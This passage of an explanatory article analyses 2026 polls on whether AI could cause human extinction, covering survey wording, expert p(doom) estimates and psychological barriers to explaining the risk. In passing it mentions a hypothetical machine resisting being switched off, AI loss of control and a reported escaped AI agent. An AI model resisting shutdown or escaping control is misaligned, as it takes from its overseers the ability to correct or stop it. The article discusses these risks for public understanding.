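Two other polls that month are often cited alongside these, although the figures that made the news were not about extinction. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That is closer to loss of control than Quinnipiac's question, but it also covers much smaller harms, such as an AI agent emptying one person's bank account. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and published the results in October.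 According to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Concern, risk and likelihood

Some pollsters ask directly whether a catastrophe is likely. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53 percent of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026 and got 27 percent for extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Here are both results beside the September figures.

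| Poll | What people rated | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | Likely | 53% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
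| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

The numbers in the last column could appear even if nobody had changed their mind all year. Fear of AI halves over the winter and then more than doubles, which looks like a trend with the September warnings as the apparent cause.

Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will end humanity could honestly sound alarmed in two polls and not in a third. She might tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is appalling. She might tell Public First that the risk is significant, as she would say of an operation that killed one patient in twenty. But she would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, because she is 95 percent sure it won't happen.

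Her brother expects machines to replace humanity eventually, perhaps in a thousand years, but this does not worry him. He counts towards the 27 percent who think extinction likely but not towards the 73 percent who are concerned, so one cannot assume that everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one. A question about likelihood measures only how probable people think the outcome is, while a question about concern measures a feeling that also depends on how bad the outcome would be. "Risk" can mean either likelihood or concern, and many people use it for a mixture of the two.

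The answer options matter as much as the question. Politico's 63 percent includes everyone who chose "moderate". The figure falls to 37 percent if only "significant" and "almost certain" are counted, and to 17 percent if only "almost certain" is. Quinnipiac's 73 percent falls to 38 percent if only the very concerned are counted. An editor could have accurately reported any of these numbers.

The 53 and 27 percent figures are harder to reconcile, because both come from questions about likelihood. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of civilisation, while "extinct" means no survivors. The Argument also polled only registered voters, and the two surveys were more than seven months apart. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap. To find out how much is due to wording, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version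 in the same week.

A condition in a survey question can also greatly change what the answers mean. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone confident that developers will have proper safeguards can agree and still expect no harm. The institute is a campaign group, so readers should take particular care to include the condition when quoting the result.

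### Small changes in wording, large changes in the result

The same problem affects polls about how fast AI is developing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February 2026, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. These polls can't reliably show whether the warnings in between changed opinion, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and nobody knows how the 16 percent who did would have answered if they had been made to choose. Opinion looks almost unchanged if they are counted, but leaving them out raises the February share to 75 percent, which would suggest that concern had eased by September.

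Support for a pause depends on the alternatives. Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred slowing down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing evidently want something milder than a pause. The CBS poll also found a preference for slowing development but not stopping it.

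A middle option has a similar effect. In June 2026 Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and 52 percent said more concerned, 9 percent more excited and 37 percent equally both. In September Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. It offered no equivalent middle answer, and 34 percent said more good. Some mildly positive people will choose the middle if a pollster offers it, so the higher figure does not mean the public had suddenly become more optimistic.

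Roser compared five recent surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive views in every one, whatever the wording. This is good evidence about the general mood, but the article title's claim that the result holds "no matter how you ask" is slightly too strong. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) reported that 45 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse. People may think of new medicines when asked about science, but of their jobs or their children's homework when asked about daily life.

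Survey results also depend on who answers. Roser used only surveys of randomly selected participants and excluded panels that anyone can join. The article cites one such open panel in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 percent agreed. People who answer carelessly inflate the share for any extreme answer, including that AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity, so small percentages at the far end of a scale are more suspect than large ones in the middle.

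### What changes when the question stays the same

To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample more than once, and few have done so about extinction. The best American series comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives.

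YouGov polls people who have signed up to its panel, which makes the percentages less certain, but a constant bias would not produce a 19-point rise among liberals and none in the other group. Some of the rise may come from changes in who calls themselves liberal. Two polls three years apart also don't show when liberal opinion changed, so the rise cannot be attributed to any particular warning.

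Politics probably explains part of this. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings of existential risk and resisted a slowdown, and people often take their cue from politicians they support or dislike. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) suggests that Democrats trusted AI more than Republicans did before Trump returned to office. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. But if party cues were the only influence, conservative concern should have fallen, and it didn't. Alarming news may have made conservatives more concerned while their leaders made them less so, but YouGov's figures cannot confirm that.

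Other polls also find Democrats more worried, by margins that vary with the question. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll for The Economist. The 17 percent who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain divided evenly between Harris and Trump voters, though many of them may have answered carelessly.

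In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while AP-NORC's figure in September was about half. Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position between the two polls, but the gap doesn't establish this because the pollsters used different samples and answer options.

General unease about AI has grown more slowly than the headlines of 2026 suggest. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52 percent a year later, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The larger shift came earlier. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, although the first survey described AI a little differently. Anger has risen more clearly. In Rutgers surveys, the share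 of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the September warnings. In March 2026, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in late September, after weeks of talk about extinction, 53 percent said so. If fear of extinction rose over that period, it did not make people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives. A person can expect AI to be useful day to day and still fear that it will eventually cause human extinction. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings, though worry about AI's impact can cover jobs and schools as well as survival.

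### Differences between countries

International surveys mostly ask how people feel about AI in general. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about products that use AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both.

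The United States was one of only three countries, along with Egypt and Palestine, where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in a Gallup and Microsoft poll of 37 countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also rank near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because many of the most worried countries are rich and have many people who use AI every day. The survey did not yet include Germany or France.

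Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell suggested that people already under stress may carry it over into their view of AI. This could explain Palestine's result but not Malta's. People in poorer countries may also expect more from the technology. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 38 percent of people in advanced economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 37 percent thought the opposite, while half of those in emerging economies thought the benefits were greater. In most countries, people who use AI often tend to worry about it less, but Gallup cannot say whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more likely to use it. Use seems to make little difference among Americans, since Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults.

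Wording complicates these comparisons too. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent more excited and 42 percent equally both, according to New Space Economy, and the excited were not the largest group in any country. Pew's results alone would suggest that the whole world was uneasy, while Gallup's would suggest that it was mostly the West.

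None of these surveys measures belief in extinction. People can like their AI tutor and also think that superintelligence would be dangerous. The closest thing to an international figure on extreme risk is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which puts the share of people concerned about loss of control at around 60 percent in various polls. These included a British government survey and a survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland by the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI. The researchers thought this share was holding steady in 2025.

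### Belief without priority

Salience matters more than belief to a politician who wants to know what voters will act on. Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. In the July 2026 survey of 1,200 adults, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1 percent in April and stayed below half a percent in every other month from January to July.

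A few worries about AI may be counted under other problems on that list, since Gallup could classify "robots taking our jobs" as unemployment. But only 1 percent named unemployment in July, so that category can't include many of them.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation asked about 2,000 people in each of five countries which problems they considered important. The use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The order of concerns is similar in the rest of the world. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most pressing problem, and the most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety.

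Public First got a very different result when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Fewer than one in a hundred Americans mention AI to Gallup, but Gallup asks an open question about today, whereas Public First asked about the next five years and had people rank a set of concerns that included AI. The open question is a better guide to what is on voters' minds in an ordinary week, while the ranking suggests how they might respond if a campaign kept reminding them of AI.

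Asking people whether an issue is important, without having them rank it against others, is the weakest test of salience. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans said it was important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These answers show that few voters would object to a safety law, but not that anyone would vote a legislator out for failing to pass one.

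The Argument's poll is especially useful because it covered both expectations of extinction and top issues with the same voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction put AI in their top two, compared with one in seventeen of all voters. The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower. But expecting extinction seems to make a voter only slightly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue, and most of the voters who named AI must have had some other reason.

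All these measures of salience, except Quinnipiac's questions about guardrails and safety standards, predate the warnings of September 2026. The warnings may have raised the figures, and Gallup's monthly question for the autumn would be the best way to check.

### Why so few people act

Fewer people have acted on the risk than say they are concerned about it. Campaigners have held protests, including a march in London in February 2026, but Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had not led to mass mobilisation. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which took a minute to sign, gathered about 134,000 names, whereas tens of millions of American voters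 think AI will probably cause extinction if The Argument's 27 percent is even roughly right.

People who worry about AI risk haven't stopped using AI. This is weaker evidence against their sincerity than it looks, because one person cancelling a subscription doesn't change humanity's chances of survival.

The simplest explanation for the inactivity is that the belief is shallow. Many people have no settled view of the probability of extinction, so when a pollster asks, they base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a film or last night's news. This would explain why the likelihood figures vary so much and why believers barely differ from other voters in their priorities. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, similarly argue that the danger remains theoretical to people as long as they don't see the effects in their own lives.

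People who believe deeply in the risk could also do nothing about it because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films when Ortutay and Sanders interviewed him, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Many Americans would have reason to feel the same. About four in ten trust neither party on AI, and 74 percent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who trust neither the politicians nor the companies may see no point in writing to them.

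People may also lack something to join. Opposition to data centres is a useful comparison. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48 percent of them strongly, and Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres became prominent in major races before the midterm elections. Opponents can go with their neighbours to a meeting of the local authority, which can refuse permission. No comparable meeting decides whether somebody builds a superintelligence. However, a data centre also threatens people with higher electricity bills, which they can feel at once, so the comparison fits the first explanation as well as this one.

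Shallow belief probably explains more than powerlessness or a lack of organisations. Those two may explain why people don't march, but people need neither power nor an organisation to tell a pollster that AI is one of their top two issues, and almost all of those who think extinction likely still don't name it. The best reply is that voters may name only problems they expect politicians to solve, in which case powerlessness would also keep AI off their lists. A pollster could test this by asking people who think extinction likely why they left AI out. If most said that nothing could be done, their belief would be deeper than it looks.

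Weakly held opinions can also strengthen quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. The comparison fits job losses, because people would notice them and could blame someone before the next election. It fits extinction less well, because voters could not react afterward. Public opinion would have to change earlier, in response to a smaller disaster or to the warnings themselves.

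## Why the risk is hard to explain to non-specialists

Many of the warnings in September 2026 included a probability, such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent". These probabilities are among the hardest parts of the warnings to explain. When a weather service gives a 10 percent chance of rain, anyone can look back over a year of its forecasts and check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days given that chance. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be alive afterward to compare the forecast with the outcome.

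### What a p(doom) measures

A p(doom) is one person's degree of confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Philosophers often explain degrees of confidence through betting. For example, someone who is 10 percent confident of an event should think odds of nine to one fair. That explanation is awkward here because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

Estimates of the risk also look alike in print, even though people arrive at them in different ways. Some scientists answer an interviewer on the spot. Thousands of researchers have typed a percentage into a survey, and participants in forecasting tournaments argue for months before they settle on one.

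Headlines often drop the condition attached to a number. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do. Her p(doom) for the century is 10 percent, but she could accurately say "20 percent" if someone asked how dangerous superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning also begins with an "if", and leaving it out turns the warning into an unconditional prediction.

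The time horizon matters just as much. A 1 percent chance of extinction every year is a much greater risk than a 1 percent chance over a century. With the yearly risk, humanity's chance of surviving the century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of extinction would be about 63 percent.

Even professional forecasters can misstate what a forecast measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported its expert panel's view of rapid AI progress by 2030 as a plain probability. But the question had asked the experts to predict what percentage of their fellow panellists would later say that the world resembled the "rapid" scenario, which is different from the probability of rapid progress. After critics objected, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose that scenario, according to the discussion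 of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

### How far the experts disagree

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) took part. Each participant got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

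| What researchers rated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "future AI advances" cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Probability that "future AI advances" cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The researchers' mean estimates are much higher than their medians because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could accurately report that researchers put the risk at 5 percent (the median) or at 16 percent (the mean).

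The answers are also inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so the probability of AI ending humanity that way can't be higher than the probability of it doing so by any route. But the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked the broader question, and the same thing had happened in 2022. The wording of the control question probably suggested a specific story, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

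Non-specialists' estimates of the risk can be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates that differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

Experts also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore believe that the experts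 agree.

The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on the organisers' slightly changed version of the question, but people who attend an evening event on AI risk are not typical. The survey of researchers is also getting old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

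### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine how a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can point to records of past accidents, but for AI, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are poor substitutes because they provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory connects progress in AI to catastrophe.

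Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. Participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

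Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record is a poor reason to trust her estimates of very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. On a common scoring rule, her average score is worse by roughly one part in ten thousand, which is too little to distinguish from luck until each of them has made about a hundred million forecasts. She could therefore overstate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold, and nobody would find out from her record.

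They also argue that a government must give people good reasons for restricting what they may do if the restrictions are to be legitimate, and that "an expert feels that it is 10 percent" is a weak reason. Officials may also interpret the number differently from the expert who gave it. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15 percent as techno-optimistic.

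A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge the probability of an unprecedented event when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

Forecasters add that changes in an estimate can be useful even if its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This reflects well on forecasting, but it is weak evidence for the value of extinction estimates, because forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from and the outcome was soon known.

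The philosopher Huw Price gives a better reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had no large statistical trials. Managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far closer. The engineers did have tests and earlier flights to go on, but Price's main point stands. When someone has to decide, doing nothing is also a decision and rests on some view of the odds.

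Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 3 percent as a measured figure. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That advice is sensible, but it works only if the range includes the high estimates.

### An expected loss of 80 million

The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply its probability by its severity. A 1 percent chance that all 8 billion people die is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would save 8 million lives in expectation.

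Suppose the estimate is a hundred times too high, and the risk is 0.01 percent rather than 1 percent. The expected loss is then 800,000 lives, and the same measure saves 80,000. A very costly restriction on AI might be worth it at 1 percent but not at 0.01 percent.

Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent has to average the two figures, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she thinks both equally likely, the average is 0.505 percent and the expected loss is about 40 million lives. That is still about half the expected loss at 1 percent, because the higher figure dominates the average. Even if she gives the higher figure just one chance in a hundred, the expected loss is about 1.6 million lives, twice what it would be if she had dismissed that figure entirely.

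A 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people works out to an average of 80 million deaths. Some people find this reasoning compelling because they already use it when they insure a house against fire. Others object that the average doesn't describe anything that could happen, because AI will either kill everyone or it won't. An insurance company covers thousands of houses, so its average loss is close to what it really pays, but humanity has only one future. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk of catastrophe is more likely than not below 3 percent.

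Critics also worry that if one counts everybody who might ever be born, the loss becomes so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything one might give up for it. This objection applies less to the example with 8 billion lives, which doesn't count future generations. But the result of that example is only as reliable as the 1 percent estimate behind it, even though "80 million" sounds much more certain than "perhaps 1 percent".

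### "Big bang, low bar"

Price offers a rule that needs less arithmetic. The worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. He wants the slogan "Big bang, low bar" to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He wrote the article because he thought even the editors of *Nature* had overlooked the principle when they dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

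His rough benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Since AI might kill everyone and not just a planeload of passengers, he treats that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so even that rate means several accidents a year, and it is unclear what would count as a single "flight" for AI. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because nearly all the estimates above are thousands of times higher.

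The rule is persuasive as a guide to what deserves attention, because scrutiny takes little effort and dismissing the danger altogether would require extreme confidence. It doesn't by itself show that governments should ban anything. A ban has drawbacks and might carry catastrophic risks of its own, for example if it left the technology to a reckless rival, and the rule's low bar would apply to those risks too.

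The rule also seems to let anyone command attention by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the second answer because they distrust those probabilities. The first answer is stronger because many of the people who are worried helped to build the field, unlike someone who makes up a threat.

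### Psychological obstacles

Even people who accept the reasoning may not feel much alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to well-known psychological quirks. Most of the experiments behind these claims were not about AI, so it helps to know what the participants did.

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered about $80, $78 and $88. If people are similarly insensitive to the scale of human deaths, 8 billion deaths will not alarm them much more than a million. But the researchers also described even the largest number as only about 2 percent of all the birds, which may have made the problem look small to every group. In other studies of this kind, people offered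 more to save more.

For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter thought that the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent. The share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers told people that humanity would have a wonderful and very long future if it survived. It also rose when they asked about zebras instead of humans. The researchers suggest that a human catastrophe makes people think of the victims and forget about the future that would be lost.

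With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80% of them would kill 6.4 billion, and going from there to extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. Anyone who cares only about people who already exist should say that the first loss is worse, so that judgment is not clearly a mistake. Specialists often define existential risk by the loss of humanity's future, whereas a non-specialist who hears the word "extinction" probably thinks of deaths. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

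People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rapidly growing series of numbers, such as yearly readings of a pollution index, and asked them to predict a later value. Often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why a scenario like "AI 2027" feels unrealistic. Presenting the growth differently can reduce the error, though. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people judged the spread of an epidemic more accurately when they heard how long cases took to double than when they heard a daily growth rate. The bias matters only if AI keeps improving exponentially, and a person who doubts that it will isn't making the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria's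 participants made.

The evidence that people avoid warnings because they can't bear to think about death is weaker. It comes from terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. In a famous 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first written about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. But the sample was tiny, and the experiment didn't test whether people avoid warnings. In 2022, 17 laboratories reported that they had tried to repeat another classic experiment on the theory with 1,550 participants and found no effect.

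A danger can also feel remote. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that students thought about activities in the distant future in terms of their purpose, and about imminent ones in terms of practical details. A warning about the end of the century may therefore stay abstract and prompt no particular action. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point with a 1977 experiment by Timothy Rogers and others, in which people remembered adjectives better after deciding whether the words described themselves. That experiment is only weak evidence about how people respond to superintelligence. There is also reason for caution in research on climate change, where making the threat seem closer has not reliably led people to act. Distance probably isn't the main problem, because the risk remains hard to explain even when people warn of extinction within ten years.

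Finally, people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this "availability heuristic" in 1973 by asking whether K is more often the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that start with K come to mind more easily, although K was more common as the third letter. The heuristic could make people too calm about AI, because they cannot remember an AI catastrophe. It could also make them too frightened, because they can remember a film about one or the latest report of an escaped AI agent. Since the heuristic could explain either reaction, it is not strong evidence for why people have one of them.

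### The reasons people give

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI and asked whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason, with some people giving more than one.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
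| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, though many of the people who raised it may still have thought the danger was real. The statement made this objection easy to raise by placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Several people noted that climate change was missing from the list, and respondents younger than the median age were more likely to raise the objection (43 percent, against 28 percent of older respondents).

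The objection that AI is not yet capable enough to worry about holds only if people will have enough time to react later, which is one of the main points in dispute. Campaigners could respond with an argument about timing, but that would not persuade somebody who thinks climate change is more urgent.

The respondents came from an online panel, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight them to match the population. People also don't always know why they believe something. Someone who rejects the idea because it sounds like a film might well write that there are more important problems.

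### When doubt is reasonable

Some obstacles would remain even if nobody were biased. People normally learn about a danger from the harm it has done, but there is no case of a superintelligence doing anything, so people draw on films instead. The 25 scholars interviewed in 2020 for Chubb, Reed and Cowling's *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) complained that popular stories alternate between AI as a miracle cure and AI as a threat that takes over. The study didn't measure how these stories affect audiences. Machines in films tend to become conscious and hate people, so a viewer may conclude that an AI without feelings is harmless. But Bostrom's theorem-proving machine would need neither consciousness nor malice to resist being switched off.

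Specialists have added to this confusion. Bareis and colleagues found that many of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar qualities, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Hardly any of the papers considered what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. Probability figures were very common. One paper suggested that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look precise.

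The review is a fair criticism of that literature, and a non-specialist who looked up the evidence there would have good reason to be unimpressed. It is weaker as an assessment of the danger itself, because the search, run in September 2024, covered two academic databases that mostly leave out the books, preprints and blogs where much of the debate takes place. The danger could also be real even if the arguments published for it are bad.

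Disagreement among experts gives people another sensible reason to hesitate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to estimate them as higher. This doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it. Of the researchers in the same survey who were asked about people's concerns over future AI, 55 percent said these were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Members of the public can't resolve this disagreement by deferring to experts, because they would first have to decide which experts to trust.

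Failed predictions make that choice harder. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but hospitals kept hiring them. People who remember this may discount his warnings about extinction. But experts have also underestimated AI. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. One of these concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, and OpenAI announced its result on those equations within three years. These errors are a reason to be less confident in anyone's dates, but they don't show that AI always disappoints. Each year that people survive also seems to count against warnings of extinction, and if the warnings were right, no one would survive to confirm it.

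The behaviour of the people giving the warning also makes it harder to believe. Most listeners assume that someone who truly believed a machine might kill everyone would stop building it, and commercial motives offer an easy alternative explanation for the warning. Price's example of the *Challenger* shows that builders can be the best source of warnings. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the rocket seals argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous in the cold, and their managers overruled them. But Boisjoly wanted to stop the launch, whereas the heads of AI laboratories carry on building. They can be sincere, but listeners have to accept their argument about less careful rivals before they can accept the warning as sincere. Amodei's proposal to slow development made his conduct somewhat more consistent with his warnings.

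## What experiments on messages have found

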